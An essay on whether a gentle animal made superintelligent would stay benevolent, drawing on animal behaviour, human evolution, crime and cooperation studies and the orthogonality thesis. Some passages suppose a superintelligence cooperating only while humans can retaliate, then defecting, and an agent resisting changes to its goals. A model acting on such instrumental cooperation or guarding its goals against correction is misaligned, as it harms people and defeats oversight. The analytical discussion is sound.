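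Male bonobos may refrain from killing partly because they lack the means. Mouginot and colleagues point out that male chimpanzees rely on allies, and that a fight can end in death when one side greatly outnumbers the other. A male bonobo usually fights alone. Starting a fight is less risky for him because his opponent is unlikely to call in allies, but he also has none to help him kill his opponent.

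Female bonobos form alliances and direct 85 per cent of their joint attacks at males, according to *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, and the injuries are sometimes severe, though in one set of 57 such attacks at most two seem to have injured the male. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) describes a violent assault by several females on an adult male. Almost the whole group was present, and the bystanders, including close maternal relatives, did not support him. Bonobos can therefore attack a victim as a group, so a lack of allies cannot fully explain their restraint.

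Bonobos are also unusually relaxed with outsiders. When two groups meet, they often merge and forage together, as *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* notes, and they may stay together for days. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found that males joined 22.8 per cent of their group's joint attacks when no outsiders were around, but only 4 per cent when outsiders were present. *The founder sociality hypothesis* reports that in captive tests, bonobos cooperate better than chimpanzees, especially over food that one animal could keep for itself, and attributes the difference to tolerance.

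An animal can tolerate strangers in the same fig tree without caring whether they eat. *Bonobos Share with Strangers* (2013), by Jingzhi Tan and Hare, came closer to testing for such concern, in experiments at a sanctuary in Congo. The bonobos gave up some of their own food to spend time with an unfamiliar bonobo, though they may have done this only for the company. But they also helped a stranger reach food when helping brought them neither food nor contact with the stranger. They did not give away food that was already in their hands when no contact was possible.

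This is the best evidence for the second step from any of these animals, because the test removed the obvious rewards and included strangers, as a test of benevolence should. The bonobos showed enough concern to do a small favour, but not enough to give up a snack.

### Dolphins

Dolphins owe some of their reputation for gentleness to the shape of their jaws, which makes them look as if they are always smiling. The rest comes from stories of rescue, some of them well documented. Joseph Siebenaler and David Caldwell described one in *Cooperation among Adult Dolphins* (1956). An underwater explosion had stunned a dolphin, and two others swam to either side of it and held it at the surface so that it could breathe.

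There are also many stories of dolphins pushing tired swimmers to shore. These are weaker evidence, because a swimmer whom a dolphin pushed out to sea would probably not survive to report it.

Bottlenose dolphins can also be violent, as pathologists in Scotland found by examining dead animals. Most harbour porpoises that washed up on the north-east coast had been injured by the dolphins, which do not eat porpoises. Ian Patterson and colleagues, in *Evidence for infanticide in bottlenose dolphins* (1998), then examined eight dead dolphin calves from the same area and concluded that dolphins had killed five. They also reported seeing an adult dolphin act aggressively towards a dead calf.

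Killing a calf can benefit a male that is not its father, because a mother that loses her calf can become pregnant again sooner. The dead porpoises were in the same size range as the dead calves, so Patterson and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of attack were related. Nobody knows why the dolphins attacked, and eight calves are a small sample from one population. But casual observers can be badly misled. Tourists had watched those dolphins from the shore for years, and most of the violence was discovered only when bodies washed ashore.

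The rescue and the killings are compatible, since a dolphin may hold up an injured companion and also batter another dolphin's calf, much as a devoted father may be a violent burglar. The second step requires concern for others outside an animal's own circle, which dolphins often seem to lack.

### What breeding for tameness changes

Wild animals are mild for many reasons, and the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev tried to isolate one of them. In the late 1950s he began breeding foxes at a research farm in Siberia. He selected them only for low fear and aggression towards people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Planet of the … Dogs?* His staff also bred a control line without regard to that trait.

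Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from its early days and later led it, described the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founders were 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Every month, a tester offered each pup food while trying to stroke and handle it. When the pups matured, at seven or eight months, the staff graded them and bred only from the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They didn't train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people so that any change would come from breeding.

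By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the testers, and Trut's team added a new top grade for them. These "elite" foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. Trut also moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, as she and Lee Dugatkin recount in *How to Tame a Fox* (2017). The pups behaved like their genetic mothers rather than the mothers who bore and raised them.

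The evidence strongly supports the first step for tameness. Breeders can fix the trait in a few decades, and animals keep it even when a different mother raises them. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from elephants, and it supports Watson's confidence that a dog's friendliness is deep-seated.

The fox experiment is less helpful for the second step. Foxes were chosen for breeding if they let a person touch them. Nobody tested whether they would make any effort to help that person, so the experiment could have produced foxes that love people or that merely enjoy their company.

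One could argue that breeding foxes for tameness might also have made them kinder, because it changed other traits that the breeders hadn't selected for. Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Hare found that kits from the tame line followed human cues, such as pointing, as well as puppies do and better than kits from the control line. Hare thinks that becoming less fearful let the foxes use social abilities they already had.

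*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), by Kathryn Lord and colleagues, weakened this hope. The "domestication syndrome" is the set of traits, such as floppy ears and white patches, that supposedly appears whenever people breed animals for tameness. Lord and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Old photographs and records show that some of those animals were already friendly and had unusual coats, so several of the traits credited to Belyaev's breeding may have been present in the founders. They also found that few other domestic species had the whole set.

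Trut and two colleagues rejected the comparison with the Canadian foxes in a reply the same year. The dispute doesn't affect the main result, since Lord and colleagues accept that selection made the foxes tamer. But their criticism does mean that the experiment started with foxes that were not fully wild, and that nobody should count on tameness to bring other good qualities. Even Hare's behavioural result doesn't show kindness, since a confidence trickster can also be very good at following other people's cues.

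### Hot temper and cold planning

The test with the food and the hand mainly reveals reactive aggression, the kind a fox shows when it panics and snaps. It could hardly reveal planned aggression, because a caged fox has nothing to gain from deliberately attacking the person who feeds it.

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that reactive and planned aggression have different biological bases, so evolution can reduce one and leave the other. On his account, domestic animals have mainly lost the reactive kind, and he believes the same is true of humans.

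In the early 1960s, Marvin Wasman and John Flynn took cats that did not normally attack rats and put electrodes into their hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Current at some points made a cat hiss, bristle and strike with its claws, while current at other points made the same cat quietly stalk a rat and bite it. The quiet attack is closer to hunting than to robbing someone, and it takes little planning. But it shows that a cat can carry out a lethal attack with no sign of rage, and that the two kinds of attack do not rely on a single circuit.

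Breeders have separated tameness from hunting behavior in dogs. A border collie stalks and chases sheep, as a wolf does when hunting, while a good livestock guardian does neither and will live among the flock. Both can be perfectly tame with people. Different kinds of aggression between dogs also seem to be separable. Mouginot and colleagues cite research that found dogs join in less group aggression against other groups than wolves do, but are not milder in every kind of quarrel within their own group.

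Comparing bonobos with chimpanzees supports the same conclusion, since bonobos have frequent minor fights but no known killings. This evidence is only suggestive, because Mouginot and colleagues counted aggressive acts without sorting them into reactive and planned. Chimpanzee raids are probably planned and most quarrels within a group are probably reactive, but a single attack may be both, as when a male who already wants to fight waits until his friends arrive. Hare, who helped develop the theory that bonobos domesticated themselves, conceded to Zimmer that it needs refining and said it may be a mistake to lump different kinds of aggression together.

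Some psychologists doubt that the distinction is clean in people. Noel Card and Todd Little pooled studies of children and adolescents in 2006 and found that those who scored high on one kind of aggression usually scored high on the other. But an individual can still have one trait without the other, just as some tall people weigh little. If the two kinds of aggression usually go together in dogs as well, the retriever's even temper is some evidence, but not proof, that it would not plan an attack.

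Bonobos have worse tempers than tame foxes. They quarrel several times a day, and many of these quarrels end in blows. But people living alongside a superintelligence would have more to fear from one calm decision to remove them than from any number of tantrums, and bonobos have a better record than tame foxes of avoiding that kind of calm harm.

### What "gentle" summarises

Calling an animal gentle summarises how it has treated certain people or animals, in certain conditions, with the options it had. A family's cat may be gentle with the baby but kill wrens. The label is accurate as long as everyone understands that it describes how the cat treats the baby.

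Great intelligence would change both an animal's conditions and its options, and some of the changes would help. A superintelligent elephant could feed itself without raiding gardens, and firecrackers would not frighten it. Much of the violence that real elephants do to people might stop. Critics who quote the death toll tend to overlook this point in favour of the gentle animal.

A superintelligence would have options that gentle animals lack, which is a reason for concern. A male bonobo that wanted to kill a rival would need allies, and the young bull elephants at Pilanesberg stopped killing rhinos once older bulls were there to restrain them. A superintelligence could act without allies and would have no elders. Nobody has seen how any of these animals behaves when it can have whatever it wants at no risk, so we can't yet call them gentle in that situation.

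Rejecting all trust on these grounds would be unreasonable, since people often trust one another in new situations. A woman who gives her brother the power to run her affairs has never seen him with that power. She relies on what she knows of his motives, and especially on times when he gave something up to help her. The retriever's owner could look for the same kind of evidence, and Tan and Hare's sanctuary experiments show that such evidence can be obtained. Their bonobos helped strangers only when they didn't have to give up food to do it. A superintelligence with the same priorities would treat people well until they had something it wanted.

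## What the human record shows

Elephants, foxes and bonobos show how mild animals behave, but only humans have become far more intelligent than the animals around them. Our ancestors were social apes that looked after their young and helped their companions, and we now decide whether most other large animals live or die. This makes us the closest real test of the third and fourth steps of the argument, that concern for others survives a large rise in intelligence and still governs what an agent does with new powers. But we are only one case, and our intelligence grew over millions of years, so natural selection had time to change our feelings as well.

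### How people may have become tame

Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham both defend the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that natural selection made humans less prone to reactive aggression, much as breeding did with dogs. Hare argues that in late human evolution, selection favoured people who were friendly within their group over aggressive people. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, dates the first signs of self-domestication to about 300,000 years ago, when our species appeared.

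The evidence for human self-domestication comes mainly from bones. Over time, human faces have become shorter, molars smaller and bodies lighter, and men's and women's skeletons have become more alike. Archaeologists look for the same changes to work out whether an animal bone came from a farm. There is also some genetic evidence. A gene called BAZ1B is less active in modern humans than in Neanderthals, which slows the movement of certain embryonic cells that help form the face, and several domestic animals have changes affecting the same cells. Wrangham also cites a comparison in which fights between two individuals were 100 to 1,000 times rarer in living humans than in chimpanzees or bonobos.

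That comparison cannot show when people became so mild, because it leaves out our extinct relatives. Skull injuries might, but one study found them in about 5 per cent of both Neanderthal and early modern human skulls, and it is hard to tell whether an injury came from fighting or hunting. Wrangham conceded in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that each change in the skeleton may have had its own cause, unconnected with aggression. In *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Gleeson and Wilson (2023) argue that even in farm animals the typical changes came from disrupted mating patterns, not from selection for tameness, which would make a short face poor evidence of a mild temper.

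Wrangham's explanation of how people became milder is less comforting than the result. He builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who proposed that the weaker members of a group began to join forces and kill its bullies. Wrangham adds that language made this less risky, because conspirators could agree on a victim in secret and ambush him. Chimpanzees apparently cannot plan such attacks. In 13 severe attacks on males by members of their own group, the top-ranking male was among the attackers six times and the victim only three times, so ganging up tends to help chimpanzee bullies. Among humans, men who were violent, dishonest or persistently selfish risked execution, so over thousands of generations, people with better tempers and more regard for their neighbours left more descendants.

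In *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, McCall (2025) doubts the part about language. Nobody knows when speech began, and Neanderthals may well have had it without developing delicate faces. He thinks competition between men for mates mattered more and depended mostly on population density.

If Wrangham is right, the human case differs from the retriever's in two ways. First, our ancestors became intelligent before they became even-tempered, since human brains were already close to their present size 300,000 years ago. The retriever has to be gentle first and stay gentle as it becomes intelligent. The sympathy we share with other apes is a better parallel, because it is older than our intelligence and has survived it. Second, people became mild because the weak could kill the strong, whereas nobody could kill a superintelligence.

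The same history also left people very good at planned aggression. *Honor in the Wild* attributes both changes to self-control, which helps people hold back when insulted and wait for the right moment to attack. Even-tempered villagers can calmly agree to execute a troublemaker.

### The large animals that disappeared

When modern humans spread out of Africa, they met animals such as mammoths, giant ground sloths and marsupials as heavy as a rhinoceros. Most of the largest species are now extinct. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which 11 survived. Smaller animals and plants suffered far fewer losses in the same period, whereas size mattered much less in earlier mass extinctions over the past 66 million years.

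Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, tried to separate the effects of people from those of climate. They collected the latest known dates for all 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years, about 6 per cent of the total. They built models in which the extinction rate depended on a single factor, and checked how closely each reproduced the decline in species. A model based on human population density was 96 per cent accurate. One based on global temperature was 64 per cent accurate, not significantly better than assuming a constant rate (59 per cent).

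The 96 per cent figure measures how well the model's curve fits the real one, not the share of extinctions that people caused. Human numbers and extinctions both rose steeply towards the present, so other things that rose in the same way might fit well too. The timing on each continent is more persuasive evidence of a human role. Extinctions in Australia increased between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago, when people probably arrived there too. In North America they increased between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, which also overlaps with human arrival. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost far fewer species.

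Some researchers still blame the climate for the decline of large animals, at least in North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in the numbers of people and large animals there. The number of animals correlated with temperature but not with the number of people. Critics replied that some of the human sites were doubtful and that old bones decay, which distorts the counts. In their 2022 reply, Stewart and colleagues removed the disputed sites and got the same result. They accept that people may have had an indirect role and that better data could change their conclusion.

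Experts remain divided over whether humans or climate killed off the large animals. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23 per cent gave humans as the main cause, 23 per cent gave climate and 20 per cent gave both, while most of the rest named no main cause. These percentages count papers, many of them about one region or species, so they do not measure how strong the evidence is for each cause. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to humans. So do nearly all studies of islands, where the large animals often lived through every earlier change in climate and died out only after people landed. Nobody can give a reliable percentage for the human share, but people were probably the main cause worldwide, though climate may have done more of the damage in parts of the north.

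The hunters killed mammoths for meat and almost certainly did not want to exterminate anything. No single hunter could have known that the species was declining across a continent. The extinctions therefore show that an agent can destroy much weaker creatures without hating them. They provide less evidence about what an agent would do if it understood the consequences, as a superintelligence presumably would.

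### Farms and horses

People do understand what happens on farms. They slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives more than 85.4 billion for 2023, or about ten per person. The great majority are chickens. Neither total includes fish, and the first also excludes the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay eggs.

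Most people who buy this meat are not cruel. A man may be tender with his dog and eat a pig that was about as intelligent, because he knows the dog and bacon is cheap. He would probably dislike watching the pig die, and he arranges his life so that he doesn't have to. His concern for animals is real, but a fairly small benefit outweighs it. The fourth step could fail in the same way, without anyone becoming malicious.

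Farmers keep the species they farm from going extinct. There are far more chickens than there would be if nobody ate them. An agent that found people useful might similarly keep many of us alive, in whatever conditions suited its purpose.

In a talk on why superintelligence does not imply benevolence, Joshua Fox distinguished between "axiomatic" benevolence, which is part of what an agent ultimately wants, and "instrumental" benevolence, which lasts only as long as others can monitor, reward and punish the agent. He illustrated the limits of the instrumental kind with how people can treat horses once they are no longer useful. The economist Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had become cheaper than a horse's feed.

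Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, replied that Fox was taking too narrow a view, since the animal rights movement has become increasingly influential. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't support instrumental benevolence. Campaigners protect horses without expecting anything from them, so their concern is axiomatic. Cannon's example shows that an intelligent species can come to care about creatures that have no power over it.

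Concern for how animals are treated doesn't always extend to maintaining their numbers. Britain passed a law against cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, long before engines replaced working horses. The law protected horses from beatings, but people didn't feel obliged to keep millions of them once they had no work. A superintelligence with the same attitude to people might treat each of us decently and still let our numbers dwindle.

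Cannon also doubts that a superintelligence without benevolence could last. He suspects that a civilisation must become more benevolent to survive its own growing power, and that a mind too rigid to respond to the same pressures would fail. This may be true of a society whose members can destroy one another, but it's less clear why it would apply to a single agent with no rivals. Cannon doesn't rely on this argument, and he agrees with Fox that engineers should take great care to build benevolence in.

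### Kind to one's own

A person can be devoted to his own people and merciless to everyone else, and this devotion and mercilessness may have evolved together. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), tested this idea with a computer simulation of many small groups. Each simulated person inherited one trait that made him either altruistic (helping his group to his own disadvantage) or selfish, and another that made him either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant.

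Altruism and parochialism were each a disadvantage alone. Altruists made sacrifices for benefits that their selfish neighbours enjoyed without contributing, and parochial people missed out on trade and other friendly dealings with outsiders. But someone with both traits would risk his life fighting for his group. When two groups clashed, the one with more fighters usually won, and its descendants replaced the losers.

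The simulated populations tended to settle into either a majority of parochial altruists with frequent wars or a majority of tolerant but selfish people with rare wars. People who were both altruistic and tolerant did not do well, because their generosity left them worse off without helping their group win wars. Under the conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for our ancestors, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could have evolved without the other.

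A simulation can show only that something might have happened, and its result depends on assumptions about how often groups fought and how completely the winners replaced the losers. Wrangham cites Choi and Bowles as an example of explanations that rely on selection between groups, and he says biologists generally consider such explanations unsuccessful. In his own account, people became helpful because members of their group would punish them if they weren't. But such punishment also gives nobody a reason to help outsiders, who had no part in it, so on either account human kindness evolved for use within a group.

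This matters more for the dog than for the elephant, because a good guard dog is already something like a parochial altruist, affectionate with its household and ready to bite strangers. More intelligence might simply make it better at both. Whether a superintelligence with this character would be good for people in general depends on whom it regarded as its own.

### The widening of concern

Humans have sometimes changed their minds about who deserves moral concern. Many societies that once defended slavery now forbid it, and the philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning played a large part in such changes. Once people have to justify their conduct to their neighbours in terms they can all accept, they find it hard to explain why the same reasons should not apply to people outside the village, or to other species. This is the best argument that intelligence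 might help kindness grow.

Wild animals have benefited too. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, wolf numbers in Europe have grown by more than 1,800 per cent and European bison numbers by more than 16,000 per cent. They attribute this to people's greater tolerance of large animals. This tolerance extends even to wolves, which compete with people for game and eat their sheep. Several countries have also banned fur farming, and Germany has banned the routine killing of male chicks.

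These gains are real, but many came once kindness required little sacrifice. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would no longer support medical research on chimpanzees, four years after an expert committee had concluded that most such research was unnecessary. Wildlife has recovered most in rich regions, where few people depend on a flock of sheep. Over the same decades, the number of animals killed for meat rose continuously. Helping these animals would mean giving up something that people eat every day, and most people have not yet done so.

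It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at finding ways to achieve goals. The people who abolished slavery almost certainly weren't born more intelligent than their great-grandparents, but they had different arguments, more wealth, and in many cases the testimony of former slaves. A superintelligence would certainly understand the arguments, but whether they motivated it would depend on what it already cared about, unless there are moral facts that bind any rational mind.

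*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how a superintelligence might come to identify with humans. Its author, who works on advanced AI, argues that a sufficiently capable system with very broad knowledge of the world would recognise humans as its forerunners, much as we feel some kinship with chimpanzees. It would also share memories with people through its conversations with them. Since intelligent systems tend to protect themselves, a system that identified with humans would protect humans too. The author thinks this would require careful engineering.

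One commenter answered that chimpanzees "don't have a lot of rights". The author pointed to Jane Goodall, who devoted her life to them. The commenter replied that Goodall's intelligence doesn't explain her devotion, since top mathematicians don't regularly become conservationists. The author answered that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, whereas a superintelligence could care about far more. This is a reasonable point about attention, but it doesn't address conflicts over land or food. Another commenter observed that people would happily sacrifice the welfare of chimpanzees for other things they want more.

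Several commenters disputed that identifying with humans leads to protecting them, since people identify with humanity and still murder one another. One added that identification is unnecessary, because an AI could value people while regarding them as entirely separate from itself, so developers might as well aim directly at making it care about them. In reply to one commenter, the author supposed a bond as strong as a mother's with her child. The author conceded that some mothers kill their children, but argued that such a mother was either not acting rationally or not in harmony with her child or society. This comes close to making the claim true by definition, since any failure to protect would show that the bond had not been good enough.

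The commenters also noticed that the analogy fits badly in one respect, because chimpanzees did not design us and we did not learn to speak by reading their writing. An AI trained on human writing might have a stronger reason to feel kinship with us than we have to feel it with chimpanzees. But one commenter suggested that today's AI models would be the superintelligence's chimpanzees, and that people would be more like its gods, and humans have often disobeyed their own gods.

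### Intelligence and crime

Comparisons between people provide millions of cases, whereas the comparison between humans and other animals provides only one. At first sight, the comparisons between people support the hopeful view that more intelligent beings behave better. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, Stewart-Williams describes a study of about 20,000 Finns in which those with lower IQs were more likely to break the law, and calls intelligence one of the strongest predictors of crime.

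The link between higher IQ and less crime is reliable but small, and plenty of intelligent people still offend. Most people with low IQs commit no crimes. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (1996), a review by Ulric Neisser and colleagues for the American Psychological Association, cites a large Danish sample in which the correlation between IQ and juvenile offending was −0.19. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences between people in how much they offend.

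Part of the link may come from the families that people grow up in. In 2012, Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström studied convictions for violent crime among some 700,000 Swedish men. Men who scored lower on the army's intelligence test at 18 were more likely to have a conviction, and adjusting for their parents' income and status hardly changed this. But when the researchers compared full brothers, who share parents and usually a home, the association was only about half as strong. Something about families besides income and status, whether genes or upbringing, seems to affect both test scores and violence.

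The link between low IQ and ordinary youth crime probably isn't explained by clever offenders avoiding arrest. In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva asked teenagers in New Zealand about their own offences. Offenders the police had never caught had IQs similar to those the police had caught, and both groups scored below teenagers who reported little offending. Avoiding detection might still explain the link for crimes such as carefully planned fraud.

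The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) pointed out on the website AskPhilosophers that much selfish and very damaging conduct in politics and business is not criminal, and that intelligent people are probably overrepresented among those who engage in it. A man who robs a shop appears in crime statistics, but a man who persuades a parliament to weaken a safety law does not, even if he causes more deaths. A superintelligence could also do harm without breaking any law, or could change the law, so a low crime rate among clever people is not very reassuring.

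### Intelligence and cooperation

Experiments can show motives more directly than crime figures can. For *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave students a test of abstract reasoning and divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the partner earned 12.

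After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated earned 48 units each per round and could expect 192 each in total. A player who cheated at once earned 50 in the first round, two more than by cooperating. But if the partner then cheated for the rest of the game, that player could expect only 25 in each of an average of three more rounds, for a total of 125.

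The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over more games, cooperation rose until it was almost complete among the higher scorers, but declined among the lower scorers. The gap came from small differences that accumulated, because the higher scorers more consistently answered cooperation with cooperation.

Foresight explains this better than kindness does. If the higher scorers had simply been kinder, they should have cooperated more from the first game, but they did not. The difference between the groups also disappeared when the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, which made a partner's future goodwill less valuable. When the researchers grouped students by personality, agreeableness, the trait closest to a gentle temperament, raised cooperation at first, but its effect faded with experience, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted.

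This shows that intelligence can produce very good behaviour between people who may not care about each other at all. It doesn't show that clever people are unkind, because the game measured what they did when cooperation benefited them, and a kind person would have cooperated too.

### Whether these findings extend to a superintelligence

In an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, one participant argued that its supporters had ignored the research on IQ and crime, and that if intelligence and goals were independent, somebody should explain why more intelligent people behave better. Another replied that big rockets blow up less often than small ones, but that nobody should build one a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V moon rocket and trust it to be safe because of its size.

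The first participant had a good answer. Big rockets are safer because an explosion would cost more, so their makers test them more thoroughly, and nothing similar explains why cleverer people should be safer. This shows that the two correlations have different causes, but it doesn't make extending either of them any wiser, because whether a trend continues depends on what produces it. A giant rocket would be safe if its makers had tested it properly, which a passenger couldn't judge from its size alone.

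The likely causes of the link between higher IQ and less crime would mostly not apply to a superintelligence. A clever teenager usually has better prospects at school and at work, so he has more to lose from a conviction and less to gain from stealing a car. He may also be better at foreseeing that he will be caught. These causes depend on a society that can punish him and offer him something better than crime. Another cause may be that cleverer people find it easier to imagine how a victim feels. That ability might well grow with intelligence, but it can also be used to hurt people.

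The thesis allows for such correlations, since it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. People at every level of IQ have much the same emotions, and the gap between the cleverest and the average person is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. A pattern among people may be evidence of how intelligence interacts with human feelings, but not of how a mind without those feelings would behave. The retriever's defenders can reasonably say that their dog has feelings close to ours, so the human pattern is better evidence about a superintelligent dog than about an arbitrary machine.

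The result on cooperation has a clearer limit. If one player could cheat while the other had to keep cooperating, the cheat would earn 50 in every round, or 200 on average over the whole game, compared with 192 for playing fair. The students cooperated because they looked ahead, but a player who looked ahead in this version would cheat, and a more intelligent player would only see this sooner. A superintelligence might keep its agreements with people for as long as they held resources it needed or could do it serious damage, and it might cooperate very well with other superintelligences. Once people could no longer retaliate, it would give up the extra two units a round only if it actually preferred to treat them well.

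## The orthogonality thesis and the objections to it

Comparisons between people cover only a narrow range of intelligence, and the superintelligent retriever would be far outside it. Philosophers have therefore approached the third step, that concern for others survives a large rise in intelligence, by asking how intelligence and goals are related in any possible agent. The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis. Sceptics often cite it as a reason to doubt that the retriever would remain benevolent, but it is a weaker reason than they suppose.

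### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning lines at right angles, and holds that more or less any pairing of the two is possible in principle. On a graph with these axes, each point is a possible agent, and nobody can infer an agent's final goals from its level of intelligence.

The thesis resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A man who believes the kettle has boiled gets up only if he wants tea. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn everything, including what is good, and still want only what it wanted before. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate people by themselves, but an agent could have a desire strong enough to override them, or could become extremely intelligent without ever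 acquiring those beliefs. An agent might also be too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a slightly painful one on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning. He might, for example, find the best surgeon in the country and negotiate a lower price.

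*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the thesis. The strong form holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak form holds only that each such combination is possible in some environment. For example, a clever merchant who loves breaking promises may prosper in a city of strangers, but in a village he would have to reform or leave, which contradicts the strong form but not the weak one.

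### A route planner with a new destination

A car's route planner shows how a goal can change while the intelligence that serves it stays the same, because the planner uses the same method for any destination. A simple planner starts from the car's position and records how long it takes to reach each neighbouring junction. It then picks the unchecked junction with the shortest time, records the times to that junction's neighbours, and keeps the shorter time whenever two routes lead to the same place. It repeats this until it reaches the destination.

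A route planner follows the same steps whether the driver enters a hospital as his destination or a bank he intends to rob. A better map or a faster processor would help him equally in either case, but no improvement to the search would change his destination.

Engineers can change a route planner's destination without changing how it searches, because the planner stores the two separately. A dog's brain doesn't store its goals separately in this way. Armstrong acknowledges this difficulty in *General Purpose Intelligence*. The orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of an AI built around a separate "utility function", a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, because engineers could replace the formula. But people and neural networks have no such formula, so he also looks for arguments that would apply to them.

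### Armstrong's case for the thesis

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Besides Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid, he mentions an agent that can't function because its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets such cases aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

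Armstrong then considers what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe, using the example of an agent whose goal is to fill the Sahara with garden gnomes. If no highly capable agent could have that goal, then a being with unlimited time and intelligence that wanted the gnomes could not build a capable helper with the same goal. A human society that spent a million years trying to design one would also fail. No system of rewards could train such an agent, and evolution could not produce one. Armstrong also treats societies as agents, so a rich society desperate for the gnomes would be unable to get them. He finds this especially hard to reconcile with what we know of human nature.

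Humans show that intelligent agents can have very different goals. Armstrong contrasts the humanitarian Charles Darwin with the vindictive Isaac Newton, and also cites Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. If engineers could copy a human brain, they could build an AI with any goal a human has had.

A critic could fairly reply that, with countless possible goals, it is modest to claim that at least one is impossible for any intelligent agent to have. But the thesis already allows for exceptions. Intelligence alone would make us safe only if every goal that would lead an agent to harm us were an exception, which is a far bolder claim. Armstrong's argument is therefore strong as a claim about which agents could exist. He admits that it doesn't prove the thesis for agents that people could actually build, though he thinks it makes the thesis more likely for them too.

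### What the thesis means for the retriever

If the thesis is true, intelligence alone would not make a superintelligent crocodile trustworthy. Armstrong likewise concludes that AI designers cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals and must work carefully to instil them.

The orthogonality thesis does not undermine the claim that a kind agent stays kind as it becomes more intelligent. On Bostrom's graph, a retriever that keeps its affections as it becomes more intelligent moves only along the intelligence axis, and the thesis allows agents at every point on that line. A sceptic who says that intelligence itself would drive out the dog's affection is claiming that intelligence pushes goals in a particular direction. That claim fits badly with the thesis, which the sceptic probably accepts.

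The thesis also gives no probabilities. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a player can't judge how likely the aces are to be on top without knowing whether somebody has shuffled the pack, and who. Similarly, both kind and unkind superintelligences are possible, and the odds depend on how a particular one comes about. Counting the possible goals and finding that few involve human welfare doesn't help, because nobody will choose a goal at random. Armstrong expects a specific team to aim for a narrow range of goals, and perhaps to miss.

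Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. It also concerns minds that engineers build from scratch, whereas the retriever already has affections.

### Whether a temperament is a final goal

The dog's defenders have a positive argument from goal preservation. Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an agent normally judges a new final goal by its present one. A superintelligent retriever whose final goal was its family's welfare would therefore ask whether the family would be better off with a protector that no longer cared about them. The answer would nearly always be no, and greater intelligence would make the dog better at seeing this and at preventing the change.

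However, the argument applies only to final goals, and people often change how they react to get what they want. For example, a shy woman who wants to act may take classes to overcome her shyness. Similarly, a calm dog that cared mainly about food would have no reason to stay calm if acting more fiercely got it more food.

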